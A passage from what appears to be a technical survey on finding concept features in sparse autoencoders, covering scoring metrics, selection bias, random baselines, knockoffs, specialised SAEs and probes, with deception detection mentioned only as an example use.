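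Features that fire on almost any text also fire on every positive prompt, so Templeton and colleagues added negative prompts and discarded features that fired on them. This mattered most for images, where many features responded strongly whatever the picture showed. When they searched with a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and removed features that also fired on a photograph of Taylor Swift, the Golden Gate Bridge feature ranked first, followed by two features for places and telephone numbers in San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails.

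Those runners-up remained because Taylor Swift has nothing to do with San Francisco or landmarks. A negative prompt removes only features that respond to both it and the positive prompts, so the most useful negative prompts closely resemble the positive ones but lack the concept. A photograph of another San Francisco landmark would probably have removed the three runners-up, and one of another suspension bridge would test for features that respond to bridges in general. Similarly, a researcher looking for a deception feature would learn more from using honest mistakes and fiction as negative prompts than from using recipes.

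### Ranking features on a contrast set

With enough examples, a researcher can replace these pass-or-fail filters with a score for every feature. The examples form a contrast set, with one group of texts that contain the concept and one group that do not. Each text has many tokens, so the researcher first reduces a feature's activations on the text to one number, such as the maximum or the average.

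Let $m_1$ and $s_1$ be the average and standard deviation of that number over the $n_1$ examples with the concept, and $m_0$, $s_0$ and $n_0$ the same for those without it. The simplest score is the mean difference, $m_1 - m_0$. Cohen's d divides it by the pooled spread of the two groups:

$$d = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{s}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{(n_1 - 1)\,s_1^2 + (n_0 - 1)\,s_0^2}{n_1 + n_0 - 2}$$

Kopf and colleagues use a variant that divides by the spread of the control group alone, $(m_1 - m_0)/s_0$. The other common scores are AUROC and F1.

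These scores can disagree about which feature is best. In an invented contrast set with 100 examples per group, suppose that:

- Feature A fires on every example, with an average strength of 22 when the concept is present and 20 when it is absent, and a standard deviation of 4 in each group.
- Feature B fires with strength 1 on 80 examples with the concept and 5 without it.
- Feature C fires with strength 1 on 20 examples with the concept, and with strength 0.1 on a single example without it.

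| Feature | Mean difference | Cohen's d | Difference over control spread | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.75 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

B is clearly the best detector, and Cohen's d, AUROC and F1 all rank it first. A has the largest mean difference because its activations are large in both groups. C scores highest when that difference is divided by the control group's spread, because C hardly varies in that group. Sparse features often have a tiny control spread, which may be why this score varied so much for Kopf and colleagues, whose best descriptions of GPT-2 small features averaged 6.0 with a standard deviation of 41.

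*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs from the team behind the Qwen language models, ignores activation strength altogether. To find features for toxic text, the team counted a feature as firing on an example if it fired on any token, then ranked features by the difference in firing rates:

$$\Delta = P(\text{fires} \mid \text{concept present}) - P(\text{fires} \mid \text{concept absent})$$

$\Delta$ is recall minus the false-alarm rate. When a feature is scored only by whether it fires, its AUROC equals $(1 + \Delta)/2$, so the two scores give the same ranking. Neither depends on how rare the concept is. Under the any-token rule, longer texts also give a feature more chances to fire, so if the toxic examples were longer on average, irrelevant features would gain a positive $\Delta$.

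F1 does depend on how common the concept is, so a raw F1 means little on its own. A feature that fires on everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to $\pi$, the share of examples that contain the concept. Its F1 is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1 + \pi}$$

In a contrast set with equal groups, that comes to 0.67, which is what feature A scored.

Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, selected only features that beat this always-firing baseline by 0.2. They studied p-IgGen, a small language model of antibody sequences, and looked for features that identify which of six genes, IGHJ1 to IGHJ6, contributed one segment of the antibody. The shares below follow from their baselines.

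| Gene | Share of sequences | Always-firing F1 | Required F1 | Best feature's F1 | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGHJ1 | 2% | 0.044 | 0.244 | 0.366 | Yes |
| IGHJ5 | 25% | 0.398 | 0.598 | 0.486 | No |
| IGHJ4 | 34% | 0.513 | 0.713 | 0.752 | Yes |

The best IGHJ5 feature has a higher raw F1 than the best IGHJ1 feature, but it scores only 0.09 above a feature that carries no information, while the IGHJ1 feature scores 0.32 above. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.2 margin is somewhat arbitrary and that features just below it probably still carry information about the gene.

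A high score on whole sequences also does not show what a feature responds to. Of the three features with the highest F1 for IGHJ4, the top two fired on residues that all human IGHJ genes share. Both features apparently depended on the residues just before those, which differ between genes. Only the third feature fired on a residue unique to IGHJ4.

A concept's prevalence also matters when the researcher applies the chosen feature. Suppose a feature has a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. On a balanced contrast set, its precision and F1 are both 0.9. In ordinary text where 1 per cent of passages contain the concept, its precision falls to 0.08 and its F1 to 0.15. Contrast sets are usually balanced because rare concepts would otherwise supply too few examples, so researchers should recalculate precision for the text they intend to study.

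### Comparing directions

A researcher who already has a vector for the concept can look for the feature that points in the most similar direction. The score is the cosine similarity between the vector $\mathbf{v}$ and each decoder direction:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The vector usually comes from a linear probe or from a difference of means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. The two can differ even when both are correct, because a probe gives a direction for detecting the concept, while a difference of means estimates the direction the model adds to its activations to represent it.

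For example, suppose a model represents two independent concepts by $\mathbf{a}_1 = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{a}_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. A probe that reads the first concept without interference from the second must be perpendicular to $\mathbf{a}_2$, so it points along $(0.8, -0.6)$. A feature whose decoder direction is $\mathbf{a}_1$ has a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with this probe. Its similarity with the difference of means is 1, because the second concept is equally common in inputs with and without the first, and so cancels out. It therefore makes more sense to compare decoder directions with a difference of means, and encoder directions with a probe.

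A weakness of the difference of means is that it includes anything else that differs between the groups. If the second concept occurs in 70 per cent of the examples with the first concept and 20 per cent of those without it, the difference of means becomes $\mathbf{a}_1 + 0.5\,\mathbf{a}_2$. A feature for the first concept has a similarity of 0.96 to this vector, and a feature for the second has 0.81. If the dictionary had no feature for the first concept, the search would return the one for the second, and its similarity would look convincing.

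The same score can help find features related to a known one. Templeton and colleagues found some interesting features by listing those with the highest cosine similarity to a feature they already understood. This is useful for exploring a topic, but even the most similar feature may not be very similar. In Bussmann and Leask's stitching experiment, the closest match to "make sure" was a feature for words like "suggest".

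### Taking the best of many

All these rankings compare thousands of features and keep the top few, so some features will reach the top by luck. The size of this effect is easy to estimate for AUROC. For a feature unrelated to the concept, AUROC averages 0.5, and its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

With 50 examples in each group, $\sigma$ is about 0.058. The largest of 16,384 independent draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.95 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 16,384 features unrelated to the concept should therefore have an AUROC of about $0.5 + 3.95 \times 0.058$, or 0.73. A feature with a true AUROC of 0.70 could easily score lower.

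| Examples per group | Standard deviation of AUROC | Best of 16,384 useless features |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 0.029 | 0.61 |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | 0.54 |

Adding only negative examples does not help much, which is a problem for rare concepts. With 10 positive examples and unlimited negative ones, the highest-scoring useless feature would still reach about 0.84.

The calculation assumes that features' scores are independent and that activations are continuous, so ties never occur. Real features are correlated, so there are effectively fewer of them and the best score is somewhat lower. They also have zero activation on most texts, and the resulting ties keep AUROC near 0.5. A feature that fires on only 5 of the 100 examples cannot score above 0.55.

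Luck affects the precision of such sparse features more. If a feature fires on 5 random examples out of 100, the probability that all 5 are in the positive group is about 0.028. Among 16,384 such features, about 460 would have a precision of 1 by chance.

A high cosine similarity is less likely to arise by chance. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or about 0.021. The closest of 16,384 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.08 with any given concept vector. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) calculate that a random direction has a probability below $10^{-320}$ of reaching a similarity of 0.8.

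However, real activations do not spread evenly over all dimensions. If the concept vector and the features all lay within a 100-dimensional part of the space, the highest similarity expected by chance would be almost 0.4. A similarity of 0.3 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how concentrated the vectors are, but 0.8 almost certainly reflects a real relationship, though the feature may represent a correlated concept instead.

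### Trained features against random ones

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether standard tests can distinguish a trained SAE from one whose directions are mostly random. They began with synthetic activations in 100 dimensions, built from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 features and an L0 of 20, so they had enough capacity and the right sparsity. For each true direction, they recorded its cosine similarity to the nearest decoder direction.

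When the true directions ranged from very rare to common, as concepts do in language, four SAE designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true directions, while BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU (which learns an activation threshold for each feature) recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. All four found mainly the most common directions, consistent with the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet.

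The difference was larger when every direction was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions. BatchTopK explained about 67 per cent of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a match with a similarity above 0.8. A researcher searching the BatchTopK dictionary for a known concept would almost always end up with a substitute, and could not tell this from the reconstruction accuracy.

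The result may depend as much on training as on the designs. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench and again found TopK best and Matryoshka worst, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best on the same benchmark. The two studies used different training settings and measures, and at least some of the failures probably depend on those choices.

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three partly random baselines. In the first, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, they could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the third, the encoder directions stayed random, and only the thresholds and the decoder were trained.

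At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the best baseline came close to the trained SAE on every measure:

| Measure | Trained SAE | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of the best single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts separately (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The label result shows that a feature found by searching labels may not represent a direction the model uses, even if its label is clear and scores well. Features confined to near-random directions received sensible descriptions, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities", and a language model could use those descriptions to predict when the features fired.

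The comparison is somewhat generous to the baselines. The right-hand column takes the best baseline separately for each measure, so it is itself a best-of-many result. The 0.69 comes from the SAE with a frozen decoder, whose encoder was free to learn useful firing patterns. With a frozen encoder, which is the more relevant control for detection, the best single feature's accuracy was 0.64. The gaps were also larger at some other layers:

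| Accuracy of the best single feature (BatchTopK) | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | Llama 3 8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Decoder held near its start | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Across all models, designs and baselines, the trained SAE's best feature was significantly more accurate than the baseline's in 21 of 30 comparisons, with three seeds each. Training improves single features, but by much less than their accuracy above the 0.5 guessing rate would suggest. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and explicitly not as a verdict against SAEs themselves.

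Korznikov and colleagues attribute the baselines' success partly to the number of features, since some of tens of thousands will match a concept by chance. They used 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B, so the best random direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with any given concept direction. Suppose the concept shifts the activation by 10 units and noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The shift along that random direction is 0.9, which is enough to classify about 67 per cent of examples correctly. Unlike a result from a lucky sample, that accuracy would hold up on any number of new examples, even though the feature has no special connection to the concept.

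A researcher can measure this effect by running the whole selection procedure on a random dictionary of the same size. If the best trained feature scores 0.72 and the best random one 0.64, only the difference of 0.08 is evidence that the SAE learned something about the concept.

### Choosing on one sample and scoring on another

Choosing the feature on one set of examples and scoring it on another corrects for a lucky sample. A useless feature that reached 0.73 by luck on 50 examples per group has an expected AUROC of 0.5 on fresh examples, with the same standard deviation of 0.058. A researcher who tests several candidates on the fresh examples still has to allow for the number tested. With 20 candidates and 50 fresh examples per group, requiring an AUROC of about 0.66 keeps the chance of any false success near 5 per cent.

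The Qwen team followed this procedure for toxic text. For each of 13 languages, they chose features on 4,000 examples and tested them on 1,000 others, with equal numbers of toxic and clean texts. They labeled a text toxic if any chosen feature fired anywhere in it. In English, this rule reached an F1 above 0.90 with at most 10 features, compared with 0.67 for labeling every text toxic.

That figure is for the layer that did best on the test examples, so it still has some selection bias. The bias is probably small, because chance has little effect on a score over 1,000 test examples. The team could also predict the best layer without looking at the test set, by picking the layer whose top feature had the largest $\Delta$ on the selection examples. That layer was usually the best or close to it.

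When examples are scarce, splitting the data can leave too few in each part. For toxicity, a tenth of the selection data was enough to reach about 99 per cent of the original performance, but toxic text is easy to collect and apparently has features that match it well. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows the difficulty with less convenient concepts. It splits 1,200 sequences three ways, using 60 per cent to train the SAE, 20 per cent to score features and 20 per cent to test the consequences. It requires a concept to occur at least 60 times in the scoring part, so that scores don't rest on a handful of cases. In one of its four set-ups, only 1,248 of 6,144 features had a concept frequent enough to qualify.

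A researcher who can't get a second sample can estimate how high a score luck alone would produce by shuffling the labels, repeating the whole search and recording the best score. Jedryszek and colleagues did something similar when they shifted the labels along each protein. Unlike the formula for AUROC, shuffling accounts for ties and correlated features.

### Knockoffs

Some studies need a list of features related to a concept, so the error to control is the share of listed features that are not related to it. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls this share with knockoffs, a statistical method that creates an artificial variable for each feature. This variable has the same correlations with the other features but is generated without the concept labels. It shows how useful a feature can appear when it has no relationship of its own to the concept.

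Enkhbayar applied the method to positive and negative film reviews, with an SAE of Pythia-70M, in these steps:

1. Keep the 512 features with the highest average activation, out of 32,768.
2. Generate a knockoff for each.
3. Train one linear classifier on all 1,024 variables to predict whether a review is positive, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero.
4. For each feature, subtract the size of its knockoff's weight from the size of its own: $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$.
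5. Select every feature with $W_j$ at or above a threshold $\tau$.

For a useless feature, the real variable and its knockoff are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features at or below $-t$, written $N_{-}(t)$, therefore estimates how many useless ones lie at or above $t$. Let $N_{+}(t)$ be the number of all features at or above $t$. For a target share $q$ of false discoveries, the threshold is the smallest $t$ for which

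$$1 + N_{-}(t) \le q\,N_{+}(t)$$

With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 features. The formula requires one plus the number of features with a $W_j$ of $-0.158$ or lower to be at most $0.1 \times 129 = 12.9$, so there were at most 11 such features.

The guarantee depends on realistic knockoffs. Enkhbayar generated them as if the activations followed a normal distribution, which describes SAE features poorly because they are usually zero. The first step also keeps only the most active features, less than 2 per cent of the dictionary, so it would probably exclude a feature for a rare concept before the test. The experiment used a single random seed, and the only reported accuracy, 77.4 per cent, is on the training data.

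Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the tested features carry information about sentiment and the rest are noise or accidental correlations. But failing the test does not show that a feature is uninformative, because a feature can also fail when there is too little data or when the classifier puts the weight on a similar feature instead. Enkhbayar also interprets strongly negative values of $W_j$ as a sign of misleading features, but useless features should produce some negative values by chance under this method.

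A feature that passes the test adds information about the label beyond what the other tested features provide. This is a much weaker property than matching the concept, so a feature can pass and still be a poor proxy. Seven of the ten features with the highest $W_j$ fired on more than half of the inputs, and the top one fired on 74 per cent. Differences in how strongly such features fire may help a classifier, but the mere fact that they fire is little indication that a review is positive.

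Neither knockoffs nor held-out examples protect against accidental differences that are present throughout the dataset. The question-mark feature that Smith and colleagues noticed in their study of harmful intent would have scored just as well on held-out examples from the same sources. A knockoff test could correctly have selected it, since question marks did predict the label.

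## Using several features or building the missing one

If the best single feature is a poor match, a researcher can combine several features, train new ones, or do without the SAE. Most of these options need labelled examples, and fitting features to labels weakens any claim that the SAE found the concept by itself.

### Combining features

The simplest way to combine features is a union, which counts a text as containing the concept if any feature in the group fires on it. Unions suit absorption, where a general feature fails to fire on some cases because more specific features fire instead. In an invented example, 100 of 1,100 texts contain a concept. The general feature fires on 70 of those 100, and three specific features fire on 20 more, so the union detects 90.

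| | Cases found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General feature alone | 70 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Union of all four | 90 | 15 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

F1 is lenient about such additions. It equals $2T/(N + M)$, where $T$ is the number of cases found, $N$ the number that exist and $M$ the number of texts on which the group fires. If a new feature adds $a$ correct firings and $b$ false alarms, F1 rises whenever

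$$\frac{a}{a+b} > \frac{F_1}{2}$$

When F1 is already 0.78, adding a new feature raises it if more than 39 per cent of the texts it adds contain the concept. The gain also depends on how common the concept is. If only 1 per cent of texts contained it, and recall and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the general feature would have an F1 of 0.52 and the union 0.53.

A k-sparse probe gives each feature a weight, so it can use activation strengths that a union ignores. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes with more features scored better. SAEs with a higher L0 also did better, while dictionary size made little difference.

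Choosing features one at a time can miss features that are useful only together. Testing every combination is impractical, since a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs. The answerability study *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* therefore built groups step by step. To find groups of $k$ features, it combined the 50 best groups of $k-1$ features with the 500 best single features. With up to 25,000 candidates per step, the best group may score well by chance, so it needs to be tested on fresh examples.

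Larger groups of features are also more likely to include some that track accidental cues. In Kantamneni and colleagues' data, a feature for strings of numbers identified headlines from the Obama administration with an AUROC of 0.78. Another feature, which fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation, distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. A person can spot such a feature on its own, but it is much harder to notice among 128 weighted features.

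Even a well-chosen group of features may not recover everything in the activations. On Imagenette, a small set of photographs, Zhang and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.897 with the best combination of Top-K features and 0.752 with the best ReLU combination. A linear classifier on the original representation reached 0.998 on the data used to fit it. Part of the gap may be because the classifier made more use of the labels.

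### Groups without labels

Some features make sense only as a group. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom searched SAEs of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B for features that often fire on the same token. They scored each pair by the number of tokens on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one does. They then removed the links between low-scoring pairs, which left separate clusters of features.

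The features in one Gemma cluster fire on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. A central feature fires in every case, while others respond to "one of", "some of" and "all of". For "many of", the "some of" feature is stronger than the "all of" feature, and for "almost all of" the order is reversed. No single feature in this cluster matches "many of", although the group represents the idea. A union of the features would not separate "many of" from "almost all of", because the same features fire on both. Clusters became smaller and rarer in wider dictionaries, so Clarke and colleagues suggest that they are mainly a product of small dictionaries.

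Researchers also group features by their role in a computation. An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the model's answer. To make the graph readable, researchers merge features that seem to play the same role into a "supernode". *ADAG* (2026) notes that earlier work did this entirely by hand, so nobody had settled what makes a good supernode. Its automatic method clusters features with similar patterns of influence and is designed to separate features with opposite effects on the output.

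A supernode can be missing too. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) applied an automatic pipeline to 100 graphs of prompts about state capitals. Some graphs used the model's own neurons, and others used features from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict a component's output from its input. The pipeline put 60.2 per cent of the transcoder features into supernodes, but only 21.6 per cent of the neurons. For "The capital of the state containing Burlington is", the transcoder graph had a supernode for Vermont, but the neuron graph did not.

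The usual scores for these groups measure their share of the computation. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a "replacement" score, which is the share of influence from input to output that flows through grouped features. A supernode named "Vermont" could raise this score even if its features responded to all of New England, so a high score does not show that the name is accurate.

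### Training on text that contains the concept

When a concept is missing because the training text rarely mentions it, the obvious remedy is to train on text that mentions it more often. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, fine-tuned a general SAE of Gemma 2B with 16,384 features on passages about physics. They used a sample of only 9,200 tokens to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a large web collection. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keyword, especially when they tested the SAE on physics text in a different format.

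To measure coverage, the researchers listed the ten tokens that each feature promotes most and counted how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised SAE covered clearly more of the rare tokens than an SAE fine-tuned on the whole web collection. Both SAEs began from the same dictionary, so the comparison isolates the effect of the choice of text fairly well. But the measure depends on which tokens features promote, so it does not establish that any feature fires reliably on a rare concept.

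Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss to give more weight to badly rebuilt examples. For $N$ examples with losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$, the tilted loss is

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

As $t$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose nine common examples each have a loss of 1 and one rare example has a loss of 5. The ordinary average gives the rare example a tenth of the training weight. With $t = 1$, the rare example gets $e^5/(9e + e^5)$, or 86 per cent. Muhamed and colleagues report that training this way raises recall for rare concepts but somewhat lowers precision. The method does not distinguish rare concepts from noise, so poorly reconstructed noise would also get more weight.

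In a practical test, researchers used specialised SAEs trained with the ordinary loss to remove gender information from a profession classifier that had been trained only on male professors and female nurses. The classifier's accuracy on the worst-performing group was 12.5 per cent higher with the specialised SAEs.

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs from scratch on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15 to 20 per cent more variance than general SAEs from Google's Gemma Scope collection. Example features from the medical SAEs include taste sensations and infectious mononucleosis, while those from Gemma Scope include the word "often" and forms of "get".

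O'Neill and colleagues did not count how many medical concepts had a feature, so the gain in coverage is unknown. The training run was also short, and the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues suggest that many of the medical features might change with more training.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that an apparent advantage of a new SAE design may come from its training data. It recommends that comparisons report how much data and supervision each SAE used. The medical SAEs used an existing design, so their advantage probably comes from their training text.

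### Adding features to an existing dictionary

Fine-tuning a whole SAE can damage the features it already has. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) instead freeze the original SAE and train a small second one on specialised text. The second SAE takes the full activation $\mathbf{x}$ and predicts the original's error, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Adding the two outputs gives the new reconstruction. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the idea to a series of SAEs, each trained on the error left by the previous ones.

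The second SAE had 1,024 features, about five of which fired at a time. The table compares it with other ways of adapting an SAE of Qwen2.5 7B to United Nations debates. Every method used a billion training tokens.

| Method | Variance explained, general text | Variance explained, UN debates |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Second SAE trained on the error | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 1,024 new features added to the original | 0.72 | 0.77 |
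| 1,024 features stitched in from a fine-tuned SAE | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuning the whole SAE | 0.52 | 0.85 |

Full fine-tuning performs best on the debates but loses much of its performance on general text. Training new features inside the original SAE does about as well as adding a second SAE, although slightly more features fire per token. It explains slightly more variance on chemistry and Russian text. Keeping the old features intact therefore seems to matter more than training on the error.

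The nearest feature in the original dictionary can be a poor substitute for a new one. For a new feature about hydrogen chemistry, the most similar original feature was about personal relationships, and for one about oxygen in chemical contexts, it was about numerical thresholds. The researchers checked only five features this way, and they too did not measure coverage of a list of concepts.

A second SAE trained on the first one's reconstruction error can learn only what the first fails to reconstruct. In the earlier "elephant" example of absorption, the reconstruction was perfect, so the second SAE would have no error to learn from. The method suits concepts that are missing from the dictionary, but it does not restore a general concept that narrower features already account for.

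### Keeping general features intact

Matryoshka SAEs address absorption by changing the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, require several nested parts of one dictionary to rebuild the activation without the features that come after them. Leaving out a term that discourages dead features, their loss is

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{d}_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big\|^2$$

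For Gemma-2-2B, the set of sizes $\mathcal{M}$ ran from the first 2,048 features to all 65,536.

In the "elephant" example, suppose "starts with E" is among the first 2,048 features and "elephant" comes later. With absorption of degree $\delta$, the smallest dictionary rebuilds "elephant" as $(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{a}_1$ when the true activation is $\mathbf{a}_1 + \mathbf{a}_2$. The squared error is $1 + \delta^2$, which is lowest when there is no absorption, whereas under the ordinary loss $\delta$ did not affect the error.

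At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate on first letters was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. On average, one feature per letter was enough, versus three for the BatchTopK SAE. But the variance explained was lower, at 70 per cent rather than 72, and training took about 50 per cent longer.

Bussmann and colleagues also report that Matryoshka SAEs did best on targeted probe perturbation, but that test failed Chanin's control. The first-letter results are better evidence that general features survive, but they cover only one kind of concept, and the increase in hedging means that a surviving feature may contain traces of other features. In the satellite study, which did count concepts, the Matryoshka SAE's lead over BatchTopK was small enough to be noise.

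*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE itself. The SAE sets each feature below the top level to zero whenever its parent feature does not fire, so "elephant" could fire only when its parent did. Absorption could still occur, because the parent could fire very weakly. A nested loss similar to the Matryoshka one discourages such weak firing by training the higher levels to reconstruct the activation on their own.

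Cao and colleagues found that a feature can fire whenever another does without being its parent. For example, a feature for words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", fired weakly whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" did. So besides joint firing, they require the decoder directions of both parent and child to point towards the child's concept, whose direction they estimate with a linear probe. Under this stricter definition, Tree SAEs learned more valid pairs than earlier designs, and matched or beat those designs on absorption and splitting. More valid pairs should help someone who wants a general concept together with its special cases, but they do not show that more of a researcher's own concepts have features.

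### Reserving features for labelled concepts

A researcher with labelled examples can train the SAE to represent the concept. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) first train an ordinary SAE, then continue training it on labelled examples, reserving one feature, or "slot", for each concept. They add three terms to the loss. The first rewards the correct slot for being the most active, the second reduces correlations between the slots and the other features, and the third trains the slots to help predict the answer.

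The main test used GPT-2 and questions about 1,000 invented people, covering six concepts such as birth date, university and employer. In the best layer, the correct slot was always the most active on held-out questions, and it was the most active 91 per cent of the time when the questions were worded in new ways. Adding the direction of a different slot changed the answer to the fact matching that slot 85 per cent of the time, so a question about someone's birth date might produce their university. The ordinary SAE spread each concept over hundreds or thousands of features.

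Coverage of the six concepts is complete by design. The training also assumes that every input contains exactly one of them, so the accuracy figures measure whether the slots tell relations apart. A researcher looking for deception would also need a slot that stays inactive when deception is absent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one mapping is "a product of the supervised training objective" and may not reflect how the model organises the information. A slot that works well is therefore no evidence that the model has a matching unit of its own.

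This method needs the same labels as a linear probe, so it is useful only if it does more than a probe. In a harder test with 20 relations and two reasoning steps, a probe identified the relation almost perfectly, but adding the probe's direction changed the answer less often than adding a slot's direction. The method's advantage seems to be in controlling the answer rather than detecting the relation, at least for a small model and artificial data. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) goes further by fixing the concept structure in advance and training only a decoder, with editing as its first application.

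### Finding concepts and using known ones

A researcher with labels can also skip the SAE and use a linear probe or a difference of means. Peng and colleagues argue that this is usually better for a known concept. Many methods can detect such a concept or steer towards it. The SAE is also at a disadvantage because its features cannot contain more information than the activation they come from.

They think an SAE is good for listing candidates when nobody knows which concept matters. In one of their examples, researchers wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on vectors representing the headlines, picked the features that predicted clicks and had a language model label them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than using topic models or asking a language model directly. In another example, researchers found that a feature for "rabbit"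 was active at the end of a poem's first line, before the model had written the second line, which ends with that word. Further experiments supported the idea that the model plans its rhymes.

On this view, an unreliable feature does less harm in discovery than in detection or steering, where its errors directly affect the result. In discovery, once the feature has suggested a concept, the researcher can stop using it and label the data for that concept directly, which will also show if the suggestion was wrong.

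Several findings complicate the distinction:

- SAEs can do well on known concepts. Goodfire's detector for personal information is one case, and Peng and colleagues themselves cite a growing number of positive results.
- Less information does not have to mean lower accuracy, because features are non-linear.
- Other methods can discover things too. Kantamneni and colleagues first noticed the punctuation difference between human and ChatGPT texts through an SAE feature. They then reached the same conclusion by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens and seeing where it responded most.

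Kantamneni and colleagues still see advantages to SAEs in that last case, because public feature labels already exist and separate features can reveal several patterns, while one probe reveals only the main one.

Missing features are a more serious problem for the argument. Checking candidates rules out false leads but cannot recover a concept that never became a candidate. If no feature matches the concept that best predicts clicks, the search will return its closest proxies, which may pass the check because they also predict clicks. A discovery study can therefore have good precision while its recall remains unknown.

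Researchers can estimate that recall by looking for concepts already known to be present. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained SAEs on 56,300 fish images without labels, then tested them on 4,600 other images annotated with ten body parts. It found good matches for parts such as the head, eye and dorsal fin. This supports using SAEs for discovery, though body parts appear in most fish images and are easier to learn than rare concepts.

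Peng and colleagues answer the objection that the most important problems involve known concepts by saying that open questions are common in model auditing, health and the social sciences. They also say that they do not rule out success with known concepts, in response to the objection that the distinction is too sharp. Neither reply helps a researcher who has already named a concept and found no feature for it. The dictionary may still be useful earlier, for instance to find different kinds of deception worth labelling before training a probe on them.

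### How many labelled examples a probe needs

The main objection to probes is that examples of a rare behaviour may be hard to get. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested this on spam in emails, with Gemma 2 9B, and on dishonest answers, with Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes on small numbers of positive examples, with either an equal number of negative examples or many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

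The table gives the average benefit of the extra negative examples for the five best probes. Recall here is the share of positive cases a probe finds when its threshold allows false alarms on 1 per cent of negative cases.

| Concept | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
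| Dishonesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |

A simple calculation suggests why negative examples help and why the benefit is limited. In a difference of means, the random error in each coordinate has a variance proportional to

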